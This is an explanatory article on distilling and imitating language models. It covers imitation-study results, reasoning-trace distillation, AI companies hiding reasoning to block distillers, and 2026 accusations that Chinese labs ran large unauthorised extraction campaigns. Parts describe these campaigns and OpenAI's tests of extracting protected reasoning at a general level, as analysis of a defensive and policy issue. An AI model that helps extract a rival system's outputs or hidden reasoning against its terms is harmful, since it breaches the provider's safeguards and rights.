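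The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two versions of LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion) on amounts of data ranging from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer.

Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers were surprised by how good the answers looked. Adding more imitation data soon stopped raising the ratings, but using a larger base model kept raising them. GPT-4 also judged the answers, and its ratings followed the same pattern.

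On the benchmarks, by contrast, training on the broad set brought no improvement over the base model and sometimes lowered its scores. This was true of MMLU, Natural Questions and HumanEval, a programming test. On Natural Questions, where ChatGPT itself scored 31, the results depended heavily on the choice of training examples.

| Training data from ChatGPT | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
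| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Trivia questions | 22 | 27 |

After training on the trivia questions, the larger model made up 7 of the 11 points by which it had trailed ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that copying one narrow skill is far more feasible than copying everything a model can do.

Some of these differences may come from the form of the answers. An answer must match the reference exactly to count as correct, so a model trained to chat can lose the point by putting the right name inside a paragraph. The trivia examples had answers of just a few words, which suits this scoring. The reported learning rate of 0.002 is also very high for full fine-tuning of models this size. If it isn't a misprint, the large training steps could have damaged some of the models' existing knowledge.

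### Why the crowd workers were impressed

The imitation models had learned to sound like ChatGPT. The researchers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on several measures of style, and used a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt as a rough upper limit on similarity.

| Measure | LLaMA, no imitation | 20 million tokens | 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
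| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length with ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

One prompt asked how a family of reinforcement learning algorithms improves on an older one. The imitator gave an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, just as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong. A crowd worker without training in the subject would have trouble noticing the errors. The researchers also left out prompts about code because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably, so the ratings didn't cover a skill on which the imitators were weak.

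Gudibande and colleagues attribute the gap in knowledge to pretraining. ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than LLaMA, and an imitation set roughly a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data couldn't make up the difference. Style is easier to learn because nearly every example shows it, whereas a particular fact may appear once or not at all. Fine-tuning a model on answers it has no basis for can also teach it to guess, as with the obscure doctor's birth year.

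These results suggest that a strong base model protects a company's product well against imitation, because imitation didn't close a large gap in pretraining. They also suggest that if two companies have equally good base models, either can easily copy the other's persona and behaviour. Gudibande and colleagues therefore thought that a company that fine-tunes somebody else's base model on private data would be more exposed to imitation than one with a better base model. The results are evidence against the claim that a good instruct model is harder to reproduce than a good base model, at least for the assistants of 2023.

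The study tried only supervised fine-tuning, on fairly small base models and with simple ways of collecting data. The researchers acknowledge that using the target model for reinforcement learning or choosing requests more cleverly might have worked better.

### What reasoning traces add

The imitators of 2023 trained on finished answers. A reasoning model also writes a trace, the working that comes before its answer, and a student model trains on every token of it. For a mathematics problem, the answer may be a single number, while the trace can contain thousands of tokens of calculations, checks and abandoned attempts.

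In January 2025, DeepSeek used its 671-billion-parameter model R1 to teach six smaller models from two families of base model, according to the online course Brain Drip. It trained them on filtered traces from R1 with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. According to the newsletter The Sequence, the 32-billion-parameter model began to solve competition mathematics, and the 7-billion-parameter one checked its own work and tried alternative approaches. Because the smaller models never trained on their own text, the newsletter's writer was surprised that such simple imitation worked.

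These results are much better than those of the ChatGPT imitators, probably because mathematics depends on methods that recur across thousands of examples, such as checking a result by substitution, while trivia depends on separate facts. The traces explain only part of the improvement, because base models had also improved since 2023 and Qwen's pretraining included a lot of synthetic data. DeepSeek also owned the teacher model, so it could collect as many complete traces as it wanted.

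A paid service may show only a summary of the reasoning, or none at all. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, give an idea of how much a student model loses without the full reasoning. They had two open models, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120B, answer questions in mathematics, science, medicine and common-sense reasoning, and kept about 283,000 correct reasoning traces from each. Two other models shortened the traces to between 9% and 21% of their original length on average, keeping the essential steps. The researchers then trained four student models on the full traces, the shortened ones or the final answers alone.

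The table shows overall accuracy for three students trained with LoRA. The traces came from Qwen3.5-397B, and Llama 3.3 70B wrote the shorter versions.

| Student | Full traces | Rewritten traces | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 52.8% | 50.6% | 39.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7% | 62.0% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.2% | 83.0% | 78.1% |

Training on full traces gave every student its best accuracy, with either teacher and either training method. Students trained on the rewritten traces kept between 89% and 96% of that accuracy, while training two to nearly eight times faster and producing reasoning 3 to 19 times shorter. Training on answers alone worked worst, and it failed with full fine-tuning, where the smallest student got almost nothing right and kept writing until it reached the length limit.

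The researchers also cut full traces to the length of the rewritten ones. For the two weaker students, this usually gave worse results than the rewriting did, so the content of a summary matters as well as its length. *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (2025) makes the related point that the choice of teacher affects the student even when every answer in the training data is correct.

A company that hides its model's exact reasoning but shows good summaries would therefore make distillation less effective without preventing it. Hiding everything would probably achieve less than the "answers only" column suggests, because those student models were trained on little more than a letter or a number, whereas a paying customer still gets a written explanation with most answers.

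### Anthropic's test of full reasoning and summaries

Anthropic ran a comparison of this kind on its own model Claude Opus 4.8. Xu reports the results in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, a student trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

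The test has 500 problems, so the 8.6-point difference is 43 problems. The student trained on summaries scored 89% as high as the other student, which is at the bottom of the range that Griot and colleagues found on much easier questions. Details of the reasoning may matter more in long software tasks, but one pair of scores is not enough to show that.

Xu's article doesn't identify the student model or give its score before the training, so its gain from Claude is unknown. If it started at 70%, the summaries added less than two points and the full reasoning about ten. If it started at 40%, the summaries added about 32 points and the full reasoning about 40, so hiding the full reasoning would have prevented only a fifth of the gain. The scores support Anthropic's view that full traces are more valuable than summaries, but they don't show that distillation made a weak model strong.

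O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI got a similar result in an experiment on coding and defensive security. Student models trained on exact reasoning traces outperformed those trained on summaries after supervised fine-tuning and a small amount of reinforcement learning. The advantage of exact traces therefore survived at least some further training, though perhaps less than a leading model gets.

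Both companies now restrict access to their models' reasoning. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic describes early evidence that its new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI tests its own models by trying to extract their protected reasoning, and O’Shei reports that the success rate fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

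These restrictions disadvantage ordinary customers. O'Shei objects that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them, because the reasoning is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Hiding the reasoning also makes a recipe harder to copy, because a rival who could have collected many of the recipe's results without knowing how the developer produced them now has to do more of the work itself.

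### The accusations of 2026

Toner (2026) pointed out in testimony to the US Senate that large companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones, as Google does for Gemini Flash, and that academics often distil commercial models for research. The dispute is about companies that distil competitors' models without permission.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude by training models on its outputs. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude that it said breached its terms of service.

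| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic believes the company wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grades for responses, and alternative answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | coding, data analysis, tool use, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding agents and tool use |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the total. Anthropic noticed its campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

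Anthropic attributes each campaign to a specific company "with high confidence", but it has published only a summary of its evidence. It also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with these companies and supports US limits on chip exports to China. It argues that the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models and so doesn't show that the export limits have failed.

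Anthropic also argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Gudibande and colleagues found, however, that models imitating ChatGPT became less toxic as they trained on more of its answers, because they also learned to decline some requests. The result probably depends on what the imitator asks. Broad conversations include refusals, but a company that collects only answers to coding requests will get very few. It also can't copy safeguards that run outside the model, such as separate programs that screen requests.

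Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April the White House adviser Michael Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based groups of copying American models. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

In September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI went further in a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy for developing AI.

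The agencies also say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of data from American models.

That month, China threatened to take countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. GPT-5 could have helped with a later version of V3, such as V3.2 in December 2025, but not with the original R1. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download from OpenAI for free and run. These problems make the advisory a poor guide to which American model contributed to which Chinese one, but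 they don't disprove the accusation, and the agencies may have evidence they can't publish.

### Is distillation the core of these companies' work?

The agencies base their case mainly on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how hard the companies tried to collect data. Whether distillation is the core of the companies' work depends on how much the data improved their models, which the advisory does not measure.

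Lambert has tried to estimate from the February figures how much data the companies collected. If each exchange had 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning set had about 20 billion, and Lambert considers ten times as much reasonable, so the collected data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. With the same number of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek would have collected about 1.5 to 4 billion. Lambert expected that to have a negligible effect on its next model, and suspects that a small team was running an experiment.

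The February count may be far too low, since it covers only what Anthropic had detected from three companies. Xu reports that Anthropic has since turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers, though that figure may include prompts as well as Claude's replies.

The number of tokens is also a crude measure of influence, as Lambert himself says. In the LIMA study, training on a thousand examples turned LLaMA into a decent assistant, and in Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4, training on three million tokens of well-made advice to users nearly eliminated bad behaviour. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are few compared with a full post-training set, but they could have had a noticeable effect if they covered exactly the skill its model lacked. Using Claude to grade responses might have been especially valuable for tasks that a program can't check.

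Lambert argues more convincingly that training on a rival's outputs helps more with some skills than others. A company with no training pipeline for a skill can gain a lot quickly from a model that already has that skill. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he gives the example of a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead. A rival could collect suitable problems, buy solutions from a leading model and use them for a first round of fine-tuning. The choice of teacher model matters much less where many models are already good, as in ordinary mathematics.

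A stronger teacher can also produce a worse student than a weaker one can. Lambert reports that the teams behind Olmo and OpenThoughts, another open project, had great difficulty updating their recipes to use the strongest models as teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected one. NVIDIA also found that Kimi K2.6 was a worse teacher than a weaker Nemotron model. So a company that buys millions of answers from Claude still has to find out which of them help, and that depends on its base model and the rest of its recipe.

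The last obstacle is reinforcement learning, because a rival's outputs can't replace the model's own attempts, and generating those attempts takes most of the computing power. Bought answers can prepare a model for this stage, and the rival's model can write practice problems or grade some responses. But according to Lambert, getting from that initial training to a model like Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 takes a great deal of filtering, further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. He expects distillation to account for a smaller share of a model's final performance as companies do more reinforcement learning.

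The agencies state that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on it, judging by the timing of the models. Both could be partly right if Moonshot collected the data too late to use much of it, but neither has published evidence that would resolve the disagreement.

On the public evidence, "core" is too strong a word to apply to all six companies. DeepSeek has described in detail how it pretrained V4 and combined more than ten of its own specialist models, and its exchanges with Claude made up less than 1% of Anthropic's February count. The word may fit MiniMax's coding models better, but showing this would require comparing its model with and without the data from Claude. Lambert isn't a neutral judge either, since he builds open models that rely heavily on synthetic data. His account does explain why a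 company with millions of a rival's answers might still be behind that rival.

Lambert also describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power. A Chinese laboratory that can't get enough chips can pay an American company to generate training data on the American company's chips. The purchased data helps make up for the laboratory's lack of computing power as well as for its incomplete recipe, so the benefit of distillation can't be used to measure how hard the recipe was to copy.

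Restrictions on paid services may matter less as open models improve. A company can download an open teacher, read all of its reasoning and see its full probabilities, which would allow distillation in the original sense. The company would still need a teacher that suits its student. In the *MOPD* experiments, the student's scores fell even though the researchers had full access to a strong outside teacher.
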